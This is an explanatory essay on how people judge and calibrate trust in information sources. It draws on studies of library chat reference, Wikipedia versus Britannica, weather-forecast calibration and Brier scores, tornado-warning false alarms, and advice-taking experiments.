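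Transcripts can also hide errors, because their readers know only what the real user typed, whereas a proxy knows what the imaginary user needs. Connaway and Radford (2011), in a later report also called *Seeking Synchronicity*, describe a user who asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving classes". The librarian spent several minutes finding the minimum age for scuba lessons before the user explained that the question was about driving. If the user had logged off a minute earlier, the transcript would have shown a correct answer.

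White, Abels and Kaske (2003), in *Evaluation of Chat Reference Service Quality*, ran a small hidden test for this kind of misunderstanding. They asked two libraries' chat services four questions each, and in half of the chats the opening question was broader than what the questioner really wanted to know. The librarian reached the real question without the questioner's help in only one of those four chats. Six of the eight sessions produced an accurate answer, although sometimes the librarian just sent the questioner to a website to search alone. Eight sessions are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a librarian can miss the real question in ways a transcript may not reveal.

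Connaway and Radford's figures don't support their claim that asking clarifying questions "definitely boosts accuracy". They point out that librarians had clarified 73 percent of the ready reference questions they answered correctly, but librarians asked clarifying questions about as often in chats overall (74 percent). Clarification may still help, as Maryland's results suggested, but to show this the researchers would have to compare how often clarified and unclarified questions got a correct answer.

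Few potential users of chat reference had occasion to judge its accuracy. Among library users who had never tried it, 74 percent agreed that they had not known it was available. Those who did use it mostly valued its convenience. When asked which form of reference was best for accuracy, 44 percent of chat users chose face-to-face service and 33 percent chose chat. They had no published scores to judge by, and libraries kept the transcripts confidential, so the library profession learned much more from them than the public did.

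### Volunteers who answer in public

Wikipedia has a Reference Desk, where volunteers answer questions on any subject. *The paradox of expertise* (2009), by Pnina Shachaf, a library researcher at Indiana University, analyses 77 of the 2,095 questions posted there in April 2007 and the 357 responses they received. *Wikipedia Reference Desk quality analyzed* (Phoebe, 2010), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, summarises the results. Of the factual answers Shachaf's team could judge, 55 percent were accurate and 26 percent were inaccurate, and in 18 percent of cases the volunteers reached no consensus.

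Shachaf concluded that Wikipedia's Reference Desk volunteers were about as accurate as librarians, because both had scored about 55 percent. But the librarians' score came from hidden tests, while Shachaf used real questions. The chat studies also used real questions, so they are a closer comparison, and librarians scored between 78 and 92 percent in them. The matching 55 percent scores are therefore mostly a coincidence, although the volunteers may have faced harder questions, since many people bring the Reference Desk puzzles that a search engine can't solve.

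Unlike a single librarian, the volunteers could show readers where they disagreed. Each question drew an average of 4.6 responses, and a reader who saw them conflict had a reason to be careful. Outside the 18 percent of cases without consensus, about 68 percent of answers were accurate. Sorting through several answers takes time, however, as Shachaf notes.

*Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (2010) compared Wikipedia's Reference Desk with three commercial sites where members of the public answered each other's questions. It counted an answer as complete if it was thorough and covered every part of the question, and as verifiable if it gave a link or reference.

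| Site | Accurate | Complete | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Reference Desk | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| WikiAnswers | 53% | 77% | 6% |
| Askville | 47% | 84% | 43% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 32% | 75% | 25% |

The differences in accuracy fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the differences in verifiability are far too large to be chance. Completeness was a poor guide to accuracy. The Wikipedia volunteers gave the least complete answers and the most accurate ones, while three-quarters of the answers on Yahoo! Answers were complete and only a third were accurate. Users can see whether an answer is complete, so completeness could easily have misled them. Popularity was no better, since Yahoo! Answers had more than 100 million users and the lowest accuracy of the four.

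Shachaf suggested that the volunteers did well because they corrected and added to each other's answers. Her later results from Yahoo! Answers support this only in part. The responses to a question, taken together, were more complete and more verifiable than the one users had voted best, but they were no more accurate.

The volunteers referred to Wikipedia's own articles in 93 percent of the exchanges whose sources Shachaf examined, and rarely to books, journals or databases. Anyone who checked an answer against its source was therefore usually relying on Wikipedia to be accurate.

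### Wikipedia against Britannica

In December 2005 the news staff of the journal *Nature* published the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. They sent specialists 50 pairs of entries on scientific topics, one from Wikipedia's website and one from *Encyclopædia Britannica*'s, without saying which was which. They received 42 usable reviews.

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
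| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept | 4 | 4 |

*Nature* reported that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) replied that an encyclopedia with a third more errors is not close, and demanded a retraction. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because one extra error per article is a small absolute difference but a large relative one. The entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without the Mendeleev entries, the error totals would be 143 and 115, and Wikipedia would have 24 percent more errors than Britannica instead of 32 percent.

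Britannica's more serious objections concerned the procedure. One reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and marked it down for omitting matters that the rest of the article covered. The "article" on the aldol reaction combined parts of two Britannica entries with linking text that Britannica attributed to *Nature*'s editors. Some entries came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* also had not checked its reviewers' claims, and Britannica listed dozens of alleged errors that it considered correct or a matter of opinion. One reviewer had objected to "Crotone", the preferred spelling of an Italian town's name.

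Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what the two websites offered, that it had used excerpts from both, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' criticisms, but argued that the reviewers had no reason to favour either side because they did not know the source of each entry.

This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but mistaken criticisms can still make two sources look more alike than they are. Suppose that reviewers wrongly marked 40 statements in each encyclopedia. The true totals would be 122 errors for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have 47 percent more errors instead of 32 percent more. Britannica's lead may therefore have been larger than *Nature* reported. It may also have been smaller, because *Nature*'s staff discarded some of the reviewers'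 complaints, as Rough Type's *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality* points out, and nobody outside the journal knows how many concerned each encyclopedia.

Later accounts left out much of this. Rough Type quotes a technology blogger who wrote that a study had shown Wikipedia to be "just as accurate" as Britannica. The finding of about three faults per article in Britannica, which readers had long treated as a standard for other works, should have changed more minds. Even if every objection Britannica raised was valid, more than half of those faults remained.

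Neither count is an accuracy rate, because an article with four faults might contain 50 statements or 500, and some of the faults were omissions. In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues measured accuracy and completeness separately by checking Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7 percent of the information was accurate, but that the articles contained only about 84 percent of what the textbooks did. A reader could safely believe almost any statement in the articles but could not assume that an article listed every side effect.

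Drugs and science are among Wikipedia's better-maintained subjects. *Wikipedia: friend or foe?* (2009) sampled 106 articles at random from fields including entertainment, history and politics. It judged them reasonably accurate and complete overall, though some made unsupported claims or barely covered their topic. Knowing Wikipedia's average quality would therefore be of limited use to someone reading one article.

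### From banning it to starting there

Public criticism of Wikipedia began before anyone had measured its accuracy. *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*, a timeline, opens with a 2004 essay by Robert McHenry, a former editor of Britannica. McHenry compared the reader to someone visiting a public lavatory, who can see whether it looks clean but doesn't know who used it last. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, discovered that his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to Kennedy's assassination for about four months.

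Teachers had to decide what to tell students who were already using Wikipedia. In 2007 the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont barred students from citing it, after several exam answers repeated the same mistake about a Japanese rebellion. The department accepted that Wikipedia could lead students to sources they were allowed to cite, though newspapers reported the policy as a ban. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, agreed that students should not cite an encyclopedia in academic work.

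Many teachers and librarians came to advise students to start with Wikipedia but to read and cite the source behind it. This is better than a general warning because readers do not have to guess how often Wikipedia is wrong. They can use the article for orientation and check only the statements that matter to them. The advice also works equally well for good and bad articles. But following it takes effort, and a student can appear to do so by copying a footnote without opening the source.

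Wikipedia's editors have made its articles easier to check. Their rules require a published source for any statement that someone is likely to challenge. Editors can mark an unsupported statement "citation needed" and put a banner on an article that looks biased or out of date. Every article also has a public history of its edits and a page where editors discuss disputes. Readers can therefore tell a well-sourced paragraph from a doubtful one, while callers to a reference desk usually could not judge the answers they received in this way.

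These warnings can also make Wikipedia look less reliable. Reagle's *Encyclopedic Anxiety* quotes a half-joking law, credited to "OpenToppedBus", that the higher the standards Wikipedia aims for, the more substandard it will appear to outsiders. An article with three warning tags may have had more careful editors than one with none. Readers who treat a tag on one sentence as a mark against the whole encyclopedia will trust it less without getting better at spotting errors.

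### Whether readers use the signals

Few readers follow the citations. In a 2020 study of the English Wikipedia, Piccardi and colleagues found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. Clicks were more common on short articles and lower-quality ones. The researchers thought it more likely that readers clicked because the article lacked the information they wanted than because it looked weak and they wanted to check it.

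The low rate does not prove that readers are careless. Most people look up things of little consequence, such as an actor's age, and by the rule in the first section they need not check an accurate article for that. Seeing a footnote may also reassure readers who don't open it. That is reasonable if other people check the footnotes and remove bad ones, but it leaves readers dependent on editors whose diligence varies between articles.

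Some evidence suggests that people without specialist knowledge trusted Wikipedia too little in its early years. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *getting beyond accuracy in the wikipedia debate* (2006) describes an experiment in which Thomas Chesney of Nottingham University Business School asked 69 doctoral students and research staff to judge an article. About half read one from their own field, and the others read a random one. Those who read about their own field were best able to judge the content, and they rated the article as more credible than the others did, although they reported mistakes in 13 percent of the articles. The sample was small, and the two groups read different articles.

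Wikipedia's format may help readers spot errors more than its name does. The Signpost (2024) reports an experiment in which people read or heard short answers to six questions, such as how many bones are in the human body. Half of the answers contained errors or contradicted themselves. Participants received the same wording as an encyclopedia page, a chatbot's reply or a voice assistant's speech. They were better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they read the encyclopedia page, whether or not it carried Wikipedia's branding. A reader can go back over a page and notice that two sentences contradict each other, which is harder to do with speech.

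Surveys of the general public are weaker evidence on whether trust follows accuracy. When the polling company YouGov asked British adults in 2014 whom they trusted to tell the truth, about 64 percent trusted Wikipedia's authors at least a fair amount, slightly more than trusted BBC journalists, and about 83 percent trusted Britannica's. Britannica also did better in *Nature*'s error count, but few respondents are likely to have compared the two encyclopedias' errors, and long familiarity with Britannica would produce the same ranking. A poll could separate the two explanations by testing whether people trust Wikipedia more on its strong subjects than on its weak ones.

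Wikipedia's reputation has improved a great deal since the first school bans, and by its 25th anniversary in January 2026, search engines and AI companies relied on it heavily. But in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It blamed this partly on search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. Someone who reads a sentence from Wikipedia in a chatbot's answer may get a link to the article, but does not see any "citation needed" tag beside the sentence or any argument about it on the discussion page.

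## Weather forecasts and false alarms

People who read a weather forecast usually find out within a day or two whether it was right, and so do the forecasters, whereas most people who ask a librarian a question or read a Wikipedia article never learn whether the answer was right. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was of each. According to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), 98.5 percent of those he called "almost certain" came true, compared with 93.8 percent of those with his normal grade and 78.7 percent of those he called "doubtful". Anyone who saw the grades and the results knew roughly how much to trust each prediction.

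### What a 30 percent chance of rain means

In 1965 the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began adding a chance of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. One rainy day does not prove a 30 percent forecast wrong, so forecasters have to be judged on how often it rained across all the days with that forecast. If it rained on about 30 percent of those days, and the other percentages match too, the forecasts are well calibrated and the public can take them at face value.

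How well calibrated rain forecasts appear depends on what counts as rain. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler checked 6,110 forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, without knowing whether the forecasters had meant to include traces of less than a hundredth of an inch. The six-hour forecasts put the chance of rain too high if traces were left out, and the twelve-hour forecasts put it too low if traces were counted. Calibration was very good in the other two cases.

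Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on 22 percent of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 22 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau wanted a score that would reward useful forecasts without tempting forecasters to "play the system". His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared errors. In the version now common for rain, each forecast is a probability *f* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *x*)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

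| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | Rain | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 30% | Dry | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 10% | Dry | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Thursday | 60% | Dry | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the score for the four days is 0.125. A forecaster who gave 25 percent every day, which is how often it rained, would have scored 0.1875. The first forecaster's score is a third lower, and meteorologists call this proportional improvement the skill score. A forecaster who rounded every forecast to 100 percent or zero, giving 100 percent for Monday and Thursday and zero for the other days, would have scored 0.25, which is worse than giving 25 percent every day.

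False certainty does not pay in the long run either. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *f*, the score they should expect is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent but announces 50 percent therefore adds 0.04 to the expected score.

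Murphy later split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variability of the weather + miscalibration − resolution.

Forecasters cannot change the first part. Miscalibration measures the gap between each forecast percentage and how often it rained on days given that forecast. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Resolution resembles a user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but here the source does the sorting.

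### How forecasters became well calibrated

Early probability forecasts tended to overstate the chance of rain. In 85 forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80 percent or more. In 1,095 forecasts reported in 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City also overstated the chance across most of the range of probabilities.

By 1967–68 the Weather Bureau's forecasters were doing far better. In national data covering tens of thousands of forecasts, the stated chance of rain differed from the observed frequency by an average of 3 percentage points for the period just ahead and 5 points for the most distant period. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. But 7,188 assessments they had collected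 in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle had overstated the chance of rain. Their later paper, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), found the Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated, so the public could mostly believe the percentages. It also found the forecasts somewhat lacking in resolution, meaning that they did not separate wet days from dry ones as sharply as one would like.

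Murphy attributed the good results of 1967–68 partly to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities. Forecasters had also received a kind of feedback that reference librarians never had. A technical memorandum from the National Weather Service describes a six-month trial in which 26 local stations and six forecasting centres issued daily rain probabilities and received their scores every month. In another trial, 16 stations plotted their own calibration curves. Maryland's librarians, by comparison, had four surveys in about eleven years.

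Lichtenstein and colleagues found that most people tested on probability judgements, other than weather forecasters, were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They thought experience was the likely reason forecasters did better, but wanted research on how much training and what kind of feedback people need to become well calibrated.

### Forecasts that leaned towards rain

Commercial forecasters did not always match this record. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the cable broadcaster's website with the rain that fell at 42 places in the United States. When The Weather Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. Forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated. The same-day comparison counted only rain that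 fell after the researchers recorded the forecast, which may exaggerate the gap, but the next-day forecasts had a similar problem at low probabilities.

Meteorologists call the tendency to overstate the chance of rain a wet bias. Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, attributes it to what the public notices, since people remember when rain ruins a barbecue after a dry forecast but forget carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Bickel and Kim point to The Weather Channel's editing process. Staff changed a description such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder" rather than editing the percentages directly, and software adjusted the percentages to fit. The software seems to have treated all chances below 30 percent as nearly the same. This better explains the odd pattern in The Weather Channel's data, while a wish to avoid blame may explain the older Salt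 Lake City forecasts.

Users can easily correct for a steady bias once someone has measured it, for example by reading a 20 percent forecast as about 5 percent. But few users could have measured it themselves, even though they saw the weather every day. Over 40 days with a 20 percent forecast, a careful record-keeper would have expected eight wet days and seen about two, a gap too large to put down to luck. Even this person would have missed smaller errors, because the margin of error on 40 forecasts of 30 percent is about 14 percentage points. The website kept no archive of old forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to collect them daily for 14 months.

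The bias later shrank. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed nearly 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the warmer half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts gave an average 22.5 percent chance of rain, and it rained 21.8 percent of the time. The National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain, giving an average of 18.9 percent, but it rained 22.0 percent of the time. Some of that shortfall may come from the Service leaving very low chances off its website, which the researchers counted as zero.

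Most of the Service's percentages also failed a strict test of calibration, but with about 250,000 forecasts for each season and lead time, the test detects even small errors. The Service was still more skilful than The Weather Channel. Its next-day forecasts improved on always forecasting the average frequency of rain by 47 percent in the cooler months and 36 percent in the warmer ones, compared with 42 and 33 percent for The Weather Channel. Resolution added roughly ten times as much to the Service's skill as miscalibration took away.

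### False alarms on icy roads

A warning, unlike a percentage, tells people to act, and they see at once if the danger does not arrive. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after living through false alarms. Yet even a good warning system must produce some false alarms. If salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and leaving them untreated on a freezing night costs $6,000, then by the rule in the first section, the town should salt whenever the chance of frost exceeds one in six. When the chance is 20 percent, advice to salt is correct, but it will look like a mistake four times out of five because no frost will come.

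In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a road-salting game to test whether false alarms make people less likely to follow weather advice. Over many simulated nights, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt, then learned what happened. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and quotes the researchers calling their result the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions. The effect was moderate and appeared when one group received nine more false alarms than another. Slightly reducing false alarms did not make people significantly more likely to follow the advice.

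Adding the probability of freezing did more good, making participants more likely to follow the advice and improving their decisions. In earlier experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), people who saw only a predicted temperature became reluctant to act when the forecasts grew less accurate, and showing probabilities weakened this reaction. *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, a University of Washington thesis, lists these experiments among several in which giving numerical uncertainty improved both decisions and trust. This is probably because someone who reads of a 20 percent chance of freezing expects most such nights to stay above freezing, so a mild night is not evidence against the forecaster.

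The players had much better feedback than the public gets from severe weather, because they made a decision every few moments and were penalized for each mistake.

### Why tornado warnings are hard to learn from

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes et al., 2007) gives a figure of 76 percent for 2003. Even fewer warnings are followed by damage to a given house. If one warning in four precedes a tornado, and the tornado damages 1 percent of the houses in the warned area, a given house is hit after one warning in 400. A family that receives two warnings a year could ignore them all and expect its house to be hit once in 200 years. Sheltering is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 400 times as great as the inconvenience, as it surely is when the inconvenience is 20 minutes in a basement and the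 harm is death.

Sirens for other rare disasters have the same problem. Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, had several false alarms. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor describes driving up to the evacuation site each time and finding nobody else there.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people more likely to ignore tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Casualties are the most important outcome, but they do not show whether the victims had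 heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways that the analysis missed.

In a survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes in their area. However, respondents were answering about a hypothetical warning, and people may respond differently to a real one.

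Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict what residents believed that share to be, but it did predict how they responded to warnings. People might adjust their habits without being able to state a figure, or some other difference between counties might explain both the false alarms and the responses.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

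Some of the conflict may come from differing definitions of a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues found that people's definitions vary widely, and Barnes and colleagues object that official statistics treat a near miss as a complete failure. A resident who watches a funnel cloud pass two miles away may come to trust warnings more, even if the official record counts that warning as false. On present evidence a cry-wolf effect is plausible, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain. The southeastern residents also show that badly calibrated trust can be harmless. When sheltering takes little effort and a tornado can kill, someone who thinks warnings are right half the time and someone who knows the true figure should both go to the basement.

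### The cost of a missed tornado

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but they will then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the share of warnings that were false fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of fell from 75 to 58 percent. If each correct warning covers one tornado, false alarms fell from about 203 to 135 for every 100 tornadoes, and misses rose from 25 to 42. Whether this was a good trade depends on which tornadoes forecasters missed. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the newspaper that some of the missed tornadoes were of the weakest kind and little cause for concern.

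False alarms and missed events probably damage trust in different ways, although researchers have studied missed events much less. A false alarm wastes a little time and gives people a reason to doubt the next warning, and those who doubt it may stay where they are when the siren sounds. After a missed tornado, which can kill people, the public has a reason to doubt that they are safe when there is no warning. That doubt may lead people to watch the sky more closely, which could make them safer, or to stop listening to forecasters altogether.

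A miss can also be partial. *Tornadoes Without Warning* describes a damaging tornado in a county served by the Weather Service's office in Morristown, Tennessee. The office issued no tornado warning, but one of its severe thunderstorm warnings carried the label "tornado possible". The label alerted residents who read it, but not those waiting for a tornado warning.

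## Experiments on how people judge an adviser

Tornado warnings are hard to study because researchers can't control how often they are right or what residents have experienced. In a laboratory, researchers can set an adviser's accuracy, decide whether participants ever learn the right answers, and measure how much each piece of advice changes someone's mind.

### The same article under two names

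In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss tested whether people discount what they read when they distrust its source. They gave students in a Yale history course short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, while others saw that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent did.

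The students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but trusted sources changed their opinions more. The net share of opinions that shifted towards an article's conclusion was 23.0 percent when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 6.6 percent for a distrusted one.

Four weeks later, the net shift had fallen to about 12 percent for trusted sources and risen to about 14 percent for distrusted ones, so the difference had disappeared. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. After four weeks, 55 percent of the students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it, so forgetting the source doesn't fully explain the effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people stop thinking of the source when they think about the topic. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought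 the difference back.

The main 1951 results came from only 61 students, and later researchers often failed to reproduce the rise. In the 1980s, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found that the rise was more reliable when people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message, as Hovland and Weiss's students had. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this finding to warning labels on false news. People may remember a story after its link to the label has weakened, so even a warning that works at first may need repeating.

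### How far advice moves people

Most later research uses the judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Researchers measure how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a library user guesses that Montana has 600,000 people, the librarian says 900,000, and the user settles on 700,000. The user has moved 100,000 of the 300,000 gap towards the librarian's figure, so the weight of advice is 33 percent. The weight would be zero if the user ignored the librarian and 100 percent if the user adopted the librarian's figure.

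That user is typical. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually give advice an average weight of 30 to 35 percent. If the adviser is another participant picked at random, the best weight is generally 50 percent, because two people's errors partly cancel out when averaged. *Seeking advice* calls this underweighting the most consistent finding about how people use advice. Individual responses vary a good deal, since people often keep their own answer or switch to the adviser's instead of combining the two.

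Giving advice too little weight does little harm when the adviser is no more accurate than the judge. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, a judge who gives the advice a weight of one-third has a typical error only about 5 percent larger than one who gives it half. But if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 80 percent, and a weight of one-third makes the judge's typical error about 54 percent larger than it would be at the best weight. A library user who guesses at a population and then consults someone with an almanac is closer to the second case.

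Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends discounting because too much trust can have very serious consequences outside the laboratory.

Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving other people's advice* that people also discount advice more when it is far from their own opinion. This helps them tell good advice from bad if they have a rough idea of the answer, but it also leads them to reject correct answers that surprise them.

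### Losing and regaining a good reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and then revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Some unevenness is reasonable, even though it looks like a bias.

Suppose a user expects a reference desk to be right 80 percent of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten past answers, eight right and two wrong. After checking some new answers, the user's estimate should be

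(8 + new right answers) / (10 + new checked answers).

If the user checks four answers and all are wrong, the estimate falls from 80 percent to 8/14, or 57 percent. If the initial estimate were as firm as one based on 100 past answers, it would fall only to 80/104, or 77 percent. A user who checks nothing has no reason to move from 80 percent, however many questions they ask.

With the original ten-answer belief, one wrong answer lowers the estimate from 80 to 73 percent, while one right answer raises it only to 82. After a wrong answer, it would take four right answers in a row to bring the estimate back to 80 percent. Wrong answers have a larger effect here because the starting estimate is high. If the user had expected only 20 percent accuracy, a right answer would have moved the estimate more than a wrong one. Researchers therefore need to know what people expected beforehand to show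 that those people punish errors too harshly.

The calculation assumes that the user checks a fair sample of answers, but many people would check only those that look doubtful. In the first section's example, the user who could partly tell right answers from wrong ones doubted 370 of 1,000 answers, and 315 of those were wrong. If that user checked four of the doubtful answers, there would be about a 50 percent chance that all four were wrong, even though the desk was right on 55 percent of all answers. To estimate the desk's accuracy, the user also has to check some answers that look fine.

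High expectations can also stop people from checking at all. Given the costs in the first section, a user who expects 80 percent accuracy has no reason to check, and so won't discover that the true figure is 55 percent. But that calculation includes only the benefit of catching an error in the current answer. Someone who expects to use a source often should still check a few early answers, because what they learn will help them with all the later ones.

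### Judging advisers without the right answers

People who aren't told the right answers can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, and adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70 percent of the time. After each judgement, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent of the time. Only half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

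The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback trust advisers who agree with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer. This can work if the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who is right with probability *a* and an adviser who is right with probability *b* will agree with probability

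*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62 percent of questions and with the worse ones on 54 percent, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces an 8-point difference in agreement. A judge who is only guessing is right half the time and agrees with every adviser half the time. Such a judge can't use agreement to estimate accuracy, which is a problem for library users who have no idea of the answer.

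A second experiment varied agreement and accuracy independently. Two advisers usually agreed with the participant and two agreed less often, and each pair included one accurate and one inaccurate adviser. Participants without feedback rated the advisers who usually agreed with them as more competent, and did not reliably rate accurate advisers differently from inaccurate ones. Accuracy had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them, so they may have noticed slightly more about accuracy than they could report. Participants with feedback paid most attention to accuracy but still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

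In a third experiment, all three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. Participants without feedback tended to favour the adviser who agreed with them more often when they were confident. Those with feedback tended to favour the adviser who agreed with them more often when they were unsure, and whose advice therefore added more to what they already thought. Each group had about 25 people and not all of the differences were statistically significant, so this result is less secure than the one on agreement.

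Without feedback, then, a source that shares a user's misconceptions can seem more reliable than one that corrects them. The dots-in-boxes task also makes learning unusually easy, because people have a fair sense of when they have seen the difference. They may lack that sense on harder questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people adjusted to an AI assistant's accuracy only when they received feedback.

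### Confidence as a cue

According to *Trust is a two way street*, people also take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, even though the two are weakly related at best, and some advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

The advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Two of them were always right when they said "I'm sure", while the other two were no more accurate when they said it than when they said "I think". Participants followed confident advice more, whichever adviser gave it. They gave extra weight to "I'm sure" from the two advisers who were always right when they said it, but when the researchers analysed participants with and without feedback separately, this difference was reliable only in the group with feedback.

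In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues used imaginary court cases to study how people judge a confident witness who proves to be wrong. Confident witnesses generally seem more credible than hesitant ones. But an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and when both had made an error, a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one.

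It is sensible to judge advisers by whether their confidence is justified, because an adviser who sounds unsure only when there is reason for doubt shows people which answers to check. But people can punish false confidence only if they discover the mistake. They seldom do at a reference desk, so a librarian who sounds certain about everything may keep a better reputation than one who admits to doubts.

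### Judging websites by design, name and rank

On the web, readers often rely on cues even less related to whether a particular statement is accurate. B. J. Fogg and colleagues at Stanford University asked more than 2,500 people to compare the credibility of websites and explain their judgements. Participants mentioned the look of the site more often than anything else, in nearly half of their comments. This doesn't prove that design determined their judgements, since people may mention whatever is easiest to describe. Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin found that people also rely on reputation, and tend to trust a site whose name they recognise over an unfamiliar one.

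Search rank has a similar effect. Bing Pan and colleagues (2007) tracked students' eye movements as they used Google, and secretly reordered the results for some of them. The students still favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions beneath them were less relevant. When the order was poor, they examined the results more carefully but found what they needed less often.

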